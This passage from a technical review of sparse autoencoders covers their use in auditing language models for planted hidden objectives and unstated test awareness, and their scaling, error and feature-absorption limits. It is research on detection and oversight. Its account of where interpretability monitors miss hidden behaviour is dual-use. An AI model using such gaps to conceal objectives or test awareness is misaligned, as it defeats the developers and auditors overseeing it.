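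This is clearly better than ordinary SAEs, which suggests that some of their poor record in audits comes from having nothing to compare against. However, both methods compared were sparse dictionaries, so the result doesn't show whether an auditor using only prompts would have done as well. If a model keeps promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster, for example, an auditor might discover this just by chatting with it.

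The second SAE would also have to deal with a lot of ordinary reconstruction error, because the atlas leaves much of the variance unexplained in every model. It explains 47 to 69 percent of the variance in the models it was trained on, about 41 percent in Mistral and only 27 percent in Qwen. A planted objective may be odd enough to stand out from this error, but a subtler one might not.

Wu and Che also report finding something they hadn't planted. In Qwen, the second SAE had a group of latents for passages about emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and law and order as a reason to limit individual rights. Steering along these directions changed how often Qwen refused political questions and how often it used a law-and-order framing, but had no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. Wu and Che say that this is evidence about Qwen only in relation to the other four models and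 the prompts they used. Auditors want leads like this, but the earlier results of Kempf and colleagues suggest that a language model comparing Qwen's political answers with those of the other four would be a strong competitor to the SAE and much simpler.

### Questions without an answer key

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card that reports the results of its safety tests. The cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) include evidence from interpretability tools, which for Sonnet 4.5 included SAEs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) discuss these cases in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. The evidence concerned questions such as whether a model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, was reasoning about how a grader would score it, or had negative emotions it didn't express.

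Nobody has an independent way to check the answers to such questions, and Karvonen and colleagues note that the statements in the system cards about how far to trust the tools are mostly hedged. The lack of a check also limits what a comparison with simpler methods could show. If a latent for suspicious or artificial content was active but a linear probe for test awareness gave a low score, a researcher couldn't tell which to believe. Agreement would be somewhat reassuring, but both methods could be making the same mistake. The system cards are therefore evidence that a leading developer finds these tools worth using, but they can't show how much the tools improve its conclusions.

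Karvonen and colleagues, whose project Marks supervised, responded by building a test with the same kind of question and a known answer. Their system searches a model's replies to real users for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that called a function with the numbers 10 and 2. It said the function returned values from 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

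Each such experiment becomes a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The audit tests whether its estimates improve when it can also use a tool that reads Gemma's activations. With the SAE tool, it picks up to 32 tokens at a time and sees the 15 most active latents on each, with their descriptions. The other two tools are an activation oracle and a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose.

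The table shows how much each tool changed the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma, depending on how often Opus could use it.

| Tool | 2 calls | 5 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | +0.003 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Activation oracle | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | −0.008 | −0.012 | −0.006 |

None of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result on a second target model, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. Opus is a much stronger investigator than the Haiku agent in AuditBench, so these results count against the idea that SAEs would help a more capable user. The tools improved some of Opus's predictions but misled it about as often.

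### Why planted behaviours may be easier

Karvonen and colleagues think that the planted behaviours in auditing games are unusually easy to read from activations. Narrow training leaves something in the model that looks out of place. In one game, a model keeps a word secret, and an auditor can find it by looking for a concept that is active just before the model's answer but appears nowhere in the conversation. The latents for AI regulation in AuditBench were a similar clue.

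In the example with the misnamed parameters, latents for ranges, maximums and program code should all be active, and none would look out of place, because the conversation is about those things. The auditor needs to know that the names caused the mistake, but a list of active latents doesn't show that relationship. The natural-language autoencoder's prose descriptions rarely included it either. For claims where the edit really changed the behaviour, the descriptions contained an explicit causal statement in only 0.6 percent of cases.

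The information might be missing from activations, and auditors would then need methods that trace how one part of the model affects another. Or the activations might contain it, but current tools fail to extract it. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. It also excludes steering with a latent, which the persona research relied on, because steering would come close to running the experiment and reading off the answer. An SAE could therefore be useful for intervening on a model and still score nothing in this experiment.

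Defenders of SAEs usually reply that SAEs are for finding hypotheses, as with the headlines and chat answers discussed earlier, not for choosing among them. Karvonen and colleagues tried to check how much this helps when a particular behaviour needs explaining. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to an explanation, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In one case, a model had ignored a calculator's wrong answer to a sum and reported the right one, and the published cause was that it had already worked out the answer itself. In every case, both Claude models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts.

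These four cases don't involve SAEs and are too few to be conclusive, but the argument applies equally to SAEs. If a language model can list the plausible causes of a strange behaviour, an auditor mostly needs help deciding which one is right. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools can still help suggest hypotheses in other work, such as searching many conversations for anything odd or finding out what a narrowly trained model was trained to do. In both tasks, nobody has yet noticed the behaviour that needs explaining.

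## Does scaling up remove the unexplained error?

An auditor who reads SAE latents sees only the part of an activation that the latents reconstruct, and misses the error vector, $x - \hat{x}$. Defenders of SAEs often expect a wider dictionary to reduce this error. Measurements since 2024 show that it does reduce one part of the error, but it is doubtful that it reduces the others.

### What the missing part costs

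The fraction of variance unexplained measures the average size of the error, but a small error can still contain something the model relies on. In DeepMind's test on harmful requests, for example, leaving out the error reduced a probe's performance slightly on familiar data and much more on unfamiliar data. Loss recovered measures how much the model itself depends on the error, by running the model on the rebuilt activations.

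An SAE's reconstruction can look good or bad depending on the comparison. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.00, rises to 12.00 when one layer's activations are set to zero, and is 2.18 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces them. The SAE has then recovered 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2 percent. But if a model of the same family trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.18, using the reconstruction raises the loss as much as cutting training compute by 90 percent.

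In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. It recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to zeroing the layer, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. They preferred the comparison by compute because zeroing a layer does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well against it. They replaced the activations at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the model, and replacing them at more layers would presumably do more damage.

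### The scaling laws

Defenders can point out that the error shrinks predictably as SAEs grow. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 until they stopped improving, and fitted a formula to the fraction of variance unexplained. With $M$ latents, of which $K$ are active on each token, it is

$$L(M,K) = \exp\big(-0.50 + 0.26\ln K - 0.017\ln M - 0.042\ln K\,\ln M\big) + \exp\big(-1.32 - 0.085\ln K\big)$$

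The first term falls as a power of the width $M$, and it falls faster when more latents are active. By the formula, halving this term takes about 70 times as many latents at $K = 32$ and about 23 times as many at $K = 128$. The second term doesn't contain $M$, so widening the SAE doesn't reduce it. The table shows the share of variance that the formula predicts will remain unexplained. The row for a billion latents extrapolates far beyond the SAEs that the group trained.

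| Latents | $K = 32$ | $K = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.07 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit on width | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At 16.8 million latents and $K = 128$, about three quarters of the remaining error comes from the term that width can't reduce. Gao and colleagues were unsure whether such a term should exist, but their formula fit much better with it. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

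This floor can't hold at every width. As they noted, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything by having a latent for every possible activation, but its latents would tell us nothing about the model. So the floor applies to SAEs of practical width, and low error alone doesn't make an SAE useful.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar pattern on text embeddings. The error fell as a power of the width, with an exponent between 0.12 and 0.18 that was again higher with more active latents. The first term of the GPT-4 formula has exponents of 0.13 to 0.19 for $K$ between 16 and 64.

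When Gao and colleagues increased only the width of their SAEs, the squared error fell, and the damage to the model's predictions fell steadily with it. But SAEs for larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly with width. A defense that relies on scale therefore requires larger SAEs for larger models.

### Rarer concepts gain latents

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and examined what the extra latents represent. Each SAE had fewer than 300 active latents on an average token and explained at least 65 percent of the variance.

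*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether an SAE covered a concept by giving Claude a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described these latents, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. Wider SAEs covered more concepts, and how often a concept appeared in the training text largely determined whether it had a latent. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had one, while rarely mentioned elements did not. Some of the extra width split existing concepts more finely, but some went to new ones. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes that the smallest lacked entirely.

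Even in the largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of the London boroughs, although Claude could list them all and name dozens of streets in many of them. They inferred that the model has many more features than they had found. They had trained the SAEs on text much like Claude's own training data, so it was unclear which of the two datasets mattered. A concept could lack a latent because the model represents it weakly, or because the SAE saw it too seldom.

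Part of the shortfall was a training fault that left some latents dead, meaning that they never activate. In these three SAEs, 2, 35 and 65 percent of the latents were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, so multiplying the width by 32 gave only about 11 times as many working latents. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents to 7 percent in an SAE with 16 million latents by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a training term that makes dead latents model the remaining error. For dead latents, the defence that better training fixes the flaws clearly holds.

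Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, formalize the optimistic view with a simple model in which each feature is either present or absent and one latent is enough to represent it. The best SAE then represents the most frequent features first. If the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs at a rate proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss from missing features falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, where $M$ is the number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$, quadrupling the number of latents halves this loss. In this model, each new latent represents a new feature, so widening the SAE can bring the error as close to zero as desired.

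### Predicting the error

If the error consisted only of rare features, it should keep shrinking as SAEs learn them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* by studying the error vectors. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activations, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily.

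They fitted a matrix $B$ on 150,000 of the activations so that $Bx$ best approximated the error $x - \hat{x}$, and tested it on the rest. This linear map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE. A simpler linear probe predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. So the SAEs were mostly missing whole regions of the activation space, and doing so consistently. Shrinkage doesn't explain this. The rebuilt vectors were about 10 percent too short, but if $B$ had only corrected their length, $Bx$ would have pointed almost exactly along $x$. The cosine similarity between $Bx$ and $x$ was only about 0.5.

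The map divides the error into a linear part, $Bx$, and a nonlinear part, the remainder. If an SAE leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained and $B$ predicts half of the error, the nonlinear part is about 15 percent of the variance. If a wider SAE leaves 20 percent unexplained and $B$ predicts only a quarter of the error, the nonlinear part is still 15 percent, and the whole improvement comes from the linear part.

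Engels and colleagues found that in the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as SAE width grew at a fixed L0. This also held for individual tokens, and wide SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as narrow ones. In four other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. A higher L0 reduced the nonlinear part.

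They explained the pattern by assuming that an activation is a sum of features $w_i y_i$ plus a dense part $D(x)$, which no small set of directions can capture. If an SAE with $M$ latents has learned the $M$ most common features imperfectly, its error is

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i>M} w_i y_i \;+\; D(x) \;+\; \sum_{i\le M}\big(w_i y_i - f_i d_i\big)$$

The first sum contains the features the SAE has not learned yet, and it shrinks as $M$ grows. The last sum contains the SAE's mistakes on features it has learned. Engels and colleagues think the linear part of the error is mostly unlearned features and dense structure, and the nonlinear part is mostly the SAE's mistakes. Even the linear part might not vanish as $M$ grows, because the curve they fitted to the total error levelled off above the constant nonlinear part.

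To check this explanation, they made artificial activations from an SAE's reconstructions, removed some latents and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense part and of the SAE's mistakes correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed on artificial data built from random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling SAE reconstructions.

They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 points lower on auto-interpretation. This fits the idea that the nonlinear part has fewer features left to find, but the gap is small, and both SAEs did poorly.

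The nonlinear part of the error does harm the model, since each part of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. An earlier study suggested that SAE errors were unusually damaging because they hurt a model more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up work found that this extra damage disappears when the random changes point along the difference between two real activations, so SAE errors seem to do about as much damage as their size would suggest.

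Engels and colleagues also tried two remedies other than scale. They first replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches for the best latents on each token while keeping the learned directions and the number of active latents fixed. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Replacing the encoders didn't fix the SAEs in the sparse-coding experiments on artificial data either.

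Their second remedy used SAEs on the attention and feed-forward components that feed into the layer. The outputs of these SAEs, and of the SAE on the previous layer, each predicted 6 to 10 percent of the total error and 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear part. This could help researchers trace how information moves through a model, but leaves most of the error unexplained. The group concluded that there was room to make SAEs "better, not just bigger", and suggested adding a small dense channel beside the sparse latents.

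### Features on curved surfaces

Even the part of the error that comes from unlearned features may shrink more slowly than the optimistic model predicts. In that model, each feature has a single direction, but some features may need several dimensions. For example, a language model could represent the day of the week as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold and showed how a manifold can take up latents that would otherwise represent new concepts.

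Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1. But most points then need two active latents, and the average L1 penalty is $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ times $\lambda$. With eight evenly spaced latents, points are closer to a latent on average, and the penalty falls to about 1.05 times $\lambda$. With 24, it is about 1.006 times $\lambda$. These figures assume exact reconstruction. The extra latents lower the loss but reveal nothing new about the model. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments, SAEs did tile the circle in this way, and adding latents could keep lowering the loss until there were dozens.

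They then asked how an SAE should share its latents among many features. If giving $m$ latents to a feature leaves a loss of $m^{-\beta}$, the answer depends on whether $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the exponent for how quickly features become rare. When it is larger, the number of features found grows in proportion to $M$. When it is smaller, the number grows only as

$$M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

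and the share of latents that find something new falls towards zero. In one simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, a single common manifold absorbed so many latents that an SAE with 100 million found only 3 million features.

In the bad case, the loss still falls as a smooth power of the width, $M^{-\beta}$, even though the SAE learns few new concepts. A clean scaling curve therefore doesn't prove that the extra latents represent new features, and researchers also need tests like the one with chemical elements.

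Nobody has measured $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reliably, so it is unknown whether real SAEs are in the bad case. For hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05. Michaud and colleagues speculated from the scaling laws of language models that $\alpha$ lies between 0.07 and 0.34. If $\alpha$ were 0.34, a tenfold wider SAE would find only about six times as many features. They also inferred an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents in Gemma Scope SAEs activate. But the frequencies they measured fall roughly as $i^{-0.57}$ to $i^{-0.74}$, and they define the decay exponent as $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative.

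The best reply to the argument comes from the same paper. A feature normally varies in strength as well as in kind, so its points fill a thick shell instead of lying on a thin surface. When the artificial data varied in this way, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. An eight-dimensional feature would then use about 16 latents, a small share of those in a large SAE.

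Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in real SAEs, where it should produce many latents with nearly identical directions. They found no large group of such latents in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a near-copy, but in the one they examined closely, the near-copies were all dead. SAEs on an image model had many more near-copies, although these might be plain duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent. Michaud and colleagues left open whether tiling occurs in real SAEs.

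*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) later found on Llama-3.1-8B that SAEs cover manifolds with groups of latents, each active in only one region. This result falls between the compact solution and complete fragmentation. It is evidence against the hope that SAEs always settle on a few latents per manifold, but it doesn't show that the number of latents grows without limit. A single latent from such a group therefore captures only part of the concept, even if the group as a whole reconstructs it well.

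### Width and L0 in the probing tests

In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, the width of the SAE hardly affected how well SAE probes did, and the narrowest SAEs were slightly ahead on average. This suggests that missing latents were not the main reason SAE probes did worse than linear probes. If they had been, wider SAEs should have done better. SAE probes did improve with a higher L0 and when they could use more latents.

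Gao and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite result, that wider SAEs generally gave better probes on 61 classification tasks with GPT-2 small. But each of their probes used only the single best latent, and with more latents to choose from, a wider SAE is more likely to have one that fits. A probe with 16 or 128 latents can instead combine several from a narrow SAE. Their baseline was also weak, since they compared latents with single entries of the activation rather than with full linear probes.

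A defender can say that the probing datasets don't test the main benefit of wider SAEs, which is latents for rarer concepts. Concepts such as Python code, basketball players or living rooms are common in text, so even a narrow SAE should have latents for them. This view of width is a reasonable reading of the evidence on chemical elements. But it also means that scaling up is a poor answer to these particular defeats, because missing latents probably weren't why the probes underperformed.

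The benefit of a higher L0 fits the error measurements better, since the nonlinear part of the error also fell with L0 and not with width. A higher L0 may help because it gives a probe more information on each token, but the directions themselves also seem to improve. In an early progress update described as preliminary, Google DeepMind's interpretability team discarded the encoders of trained SAEs, kept the directions, and searched for the best few latents on each input. SAEs trained with a high L0 had better directions than those trained with a low L0, even when the search could use only a few latents.

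However, Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 made latents harder to explain with simple patterns of tokens, even as it improved their probe results. As L0 approaches the number of entries in the activation, reconstruction becomes trivial, and many latents are active so often that they no longer correspond to particular concepts.

### What more width can remove

A wider dictionary should slowly remove the error from ordinary features that are too rare for the current one to capture. Halving even this part of the error takes dozens of times as many latents, and progress will be slower still if some of the added latents are used to represent manifolds. The nonlinear error in the middle layers, and perhaps some dense structure, will probably remain at any practical width, though a higher L0 or a different design may reduce both.

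Widening a sparse autoencoder reduces the error by adding latents for the most common features first, which is a problem for enumerative safety. A feature that matters only in rare circumstances would be among the last to get a latent, and ordinary testing is also most likely to miss such features. Today's widths may already be enough for studying common concepts, and the more pressing question for that purpose is whether their latents are clean.

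## Can split and absorbed features be repaired?

SAE latents have two well-documented faults, which tend to get worse as the SAE gets wider. In feature splitting, a wide SAE divides a concept among several latents where a narrow SAE uses one. In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't activate on inputs where a more specific latent has taken over its role. Both happen because training pushes the SAE to keep few latents active. Researchers who have tried to repair these faults argue that the usual training loss causes them and that SAEs themselves are sound.

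### The latent that missed "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting and absorption using the task of identifying a token's first letter. They mostly used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for capitals. They didn't think this kind of splitting was necessarily a problem, since a person can easily find both latents and may sometimes prefer to have two. Splitting is more harmful when no latent is left for the general concept. For example, a wide SAE may have latents for full stops, commas and question marks but none for punctuation, even if the model uses that category.

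Absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE on layer 3, one latent seemed to represent words starting with S and detected them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although a linear probe on the same activation correctly identified its first letter and the model could spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added roughly as much of the S direction to the activation as the main latent does.

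Chanin and colleagues then switched off the "short" latent, and the model's preference for S over other letters dropped sharply. When they removed the S component from the latent's direction first, switching off the latent had no significant effect. So the model's information about the letter was in a latent described only as "short", which someone looking for S latents would have no reason to check.

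### Why training rewards absorption

Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is $p + c$ if we ignore everything else. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs this activation with both latents active at 1, giving an L0 of 2 and an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. Another SAE could keep the latent for $p$ but replace the one for $c$ with a latent for the merged unit vector $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. The merged latent alone, active at $\sqrt{2}$, reconstructs the activation perfectly, with an L0 of 1 and an L1 penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

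For this to work, the S latent has to be silent on "short" but still active on a word like "sun". If the model's activation is $p$ on "sun" and $p + c$ on "short", an encoder direction of $p - c$ does this, because its dot product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$. The S latent's failure to fire on "short" is therefore part of the solution that minimizes the loss.

Training can also get there in small steps. If the second latent takes over a share $\delta$ of the S direction, the L1 on "short" is

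$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result, but in their version the decoder directions need not have length 1, so L1 falls from 2 to 1.

They confirmed the effect on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they made one feature, present on 5 percent of inputs, occur only alongside another that was present on 25 percent, the SAE absorbed the common feature into the rare one's latent. By the arithmetic above, this reduces the L1 from these two features, averaged over all inputs, only from 0.30 to about 0.27.

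TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they allow only a fixed number of active latents, so merging two features frees a latent for a third. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in these SAEs too.

### How common are the gaps?

To count absorption, Chanin and colleagues identified the latents that track each letter. They then collected the tokens on which none of those latents activated but a linear probe gave the right letter. For each of these tokens, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the model's spelling. They counted the token as absorbed if one latent contributed far more than the rest and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe gets right.

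They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the method ignores cases where the general latent is weakly active or where several latents share the absorbed role. The method also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

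First letters are only 26 concepts, and a latent can miss cases for other reasons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test for any latent. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate the latent, but no description of it, and asked for ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on auto-interpretation, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. To check that the new texts were fair tests, they asked people to compare 62 new texts that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's original examples. Raters judged 79 percent of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for real activating texts.

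Most readable latents therefore do respond to texts like their examples. But a latent's failure to fire on "short" would barely affect the test result, because few of the ten new texts would contain that word. The test also excludes latents that are very rare or need a long context, which ruled out 79 percent of the latents in SAEs of this width. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, both in the Gemma Scope SAEs and across seven other SAE variants.

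### No fixed set of units

Splitting would matter less if, at some width, each latent stood for exactly one of the model's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) reported evidence against this. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) describes that paper as finding that when an SAE's width doubles, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts. The others represent concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

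Latents of a large SAE can also be divided into smaller parts. In earlier work, Bussmann's group trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". An SAE needs fewer active latents when a single latent represents the whole combination. So neither width gives the basic units, because a narrow SAE lacks many concepts and a wide one has latents that combine several.

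The latents also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained the same SAE on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting values. According to Chanin's summary, only about 30 percent of the latents were shared across runs. A latent that appears in one run but not another may still respond to something real in the text, but its appearance alone is weak evidence that the model has a feature in that direction.

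### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and that a simple change to the loss can largely prevent them. Their design, the Matryoshka SAE, is named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and requires several groups of them, each containing the one before, to rebuild the activation independently:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

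A small extra term revives dead latents. In the main experiment, $\mathcal{M}$ contained the sizes 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the input as well as possible without the others, which favours general concepts, and later latents can specialise.

The example of "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent is active on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs $p$ but not $c$, so its squared error is 1. If the S latent is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs neither, and its error is $\lVert p + c\rVert^2 = 2$. Every nested dictionary without the "short" latent has the same extra error. Absorption still saves an active latent, but it now increases the reconstruction error.

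Bussmann and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with several other designs, including BatchTopK, a form of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The table shows the results at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

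The drawbacks are modest. Training took about 50 percent longer, and reconstruction was slightly worse, but at higher L0 the model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from those of other designs. The difference was also visible in individual latents. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE had a latent for female words that did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", because those names had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE had latents for both names and a general latent that also activated on them.

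This is the best evidence so far that better training can fix a known flaw of SAEs. But the loss protects a general latent only if one of the nested dictionaries contains it without the specific latent. If two related features both first appear among the last 34,816 latents, the original incentive to merge them returns. The first letter of a word is an extremely common concept, so its latents probably belong to the smallest dictionary, where the protection is strongest. A rarer general concept, such as a kind of deception, might be less protected. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the dictionary sizes at random for each training batch, which could separate almost any pair, but the fixed sizes scored slightly better.

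### What SAEBench measured

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared designs more broadly. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight:

- absorption
- sparse probing
- Spurious Correlation Removal
- Targeted Probe Perturbation, which switches off the latents for one class and checks that only that class's classifier suffers
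- RAVEL, which tests, for example, whether changing some latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still knows that people there speak French

As width increased, absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Most designs also got worse at removing spurious correlations, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. This matters for the defence that relies on scale, because widening an ordinary SAE reduces its error but makes its general latents less reliable.

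Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the other SAEs. They also lost their lead in removing spurious correlations on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues think this model represents concepts like profession too weakly for the test to work. Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's tests and its baseline SAEs, so the two papers' results are not independent.

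Chanin's 2026 audit of the benchmark puts two of the five wins in doubt. He advised researchers to avoid Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation, the two measures on which Bussmann and colleagues reported clear wins over every other design. At its standard setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation had almost no correlation ($-0.03$) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse.

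The other three wins are more reliable. Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure because it tests for one specific fault rather than general quality. The fall from 0.49 to 0.05 is too large to be noise of the size he found elsewhere. RAVEL's overall score was stable when he repeated it, but he couldn't check it against known features. Sparse probing tracked the true features reasonably well, but random baselines can also score well on it. It is also noisy with a single latent, and SAEBench's version varies enough between random seeds that differences below 0.035 are unreliable.

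### Did the repair help the probes?

There is little evidence that repairing absorption closed much of the gap between SAE probes and linear probes, which it should have done if absorption were the main reason SAE probes lost. Kantamneni's group compared eight SAE designs in its probing tests, and the newer ones did only slightly better, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs on probing at every L0 they tried, but they compared SAEs with one another and used only the single best latent.

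Absorption should hurt single-latent probes most. A probe with 16 or 128 latents can include some of the specific latents too, which fills the largest holes but not hundreds of small ones. The small gain in the eight-way comparison therefore suggests that, although absorption may still do harm, the probes were losing mostly for other reasons, such as information lost in the reconstruction error or labels that depend on many concepts.

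Repairing these features can help people who read latents individually more than people who combine them with a probe. An auditor who checks whether a latent is active needs it to fire whenever its concept is present, and Matryoshka SAEs now come much closer to that for the most common concepts.

### Too few active latents

Another explanation is that splitting depends on the L0 researchers choose. Suppose an SAE may use only one latent on the activation $p + c$. If it has separate latents for $p$ and $c$, it can rebuild only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. A merged latent leaves no error. If the SAE could use two latents, merging would just reduce the number it uses, but with only one latent, merging is the only way to rebuild the whole activation. Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents that were seldom wrong but missed many cases,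 while SAEs with a high L0 tended to have letter latents that caught more cases but were wrong more often. The best L0 was about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though it varied by letter.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, developed this explanation into a theory. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few "atomic" features, at most $K$, from a large fixed set. They prove that if every combination of $K$ atoms can occur, the set is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active units, and a dictionary with fewer units in total must use at least twice as many active ones on some inputs.

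They also prove that an SAE too narrow to hold all the atoms still learns the most common ones, provided its L0 is right. If $q_j$ is the share of inputs on which the $j$-th most common atom is present, an SAE with $m$ latents is certain to recover atom $i$ when

$$q_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} q_j$$

for some constant $C$. The sum covers the atoms that don't fit in the SAE, so an atom has to be common enough to stand out from everything the SAE leaves out. If $q_j$ falls as $j^{-2}$, the number of atoms this guarantees grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, which is about 360 for 131,072 latents, up to a constant. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

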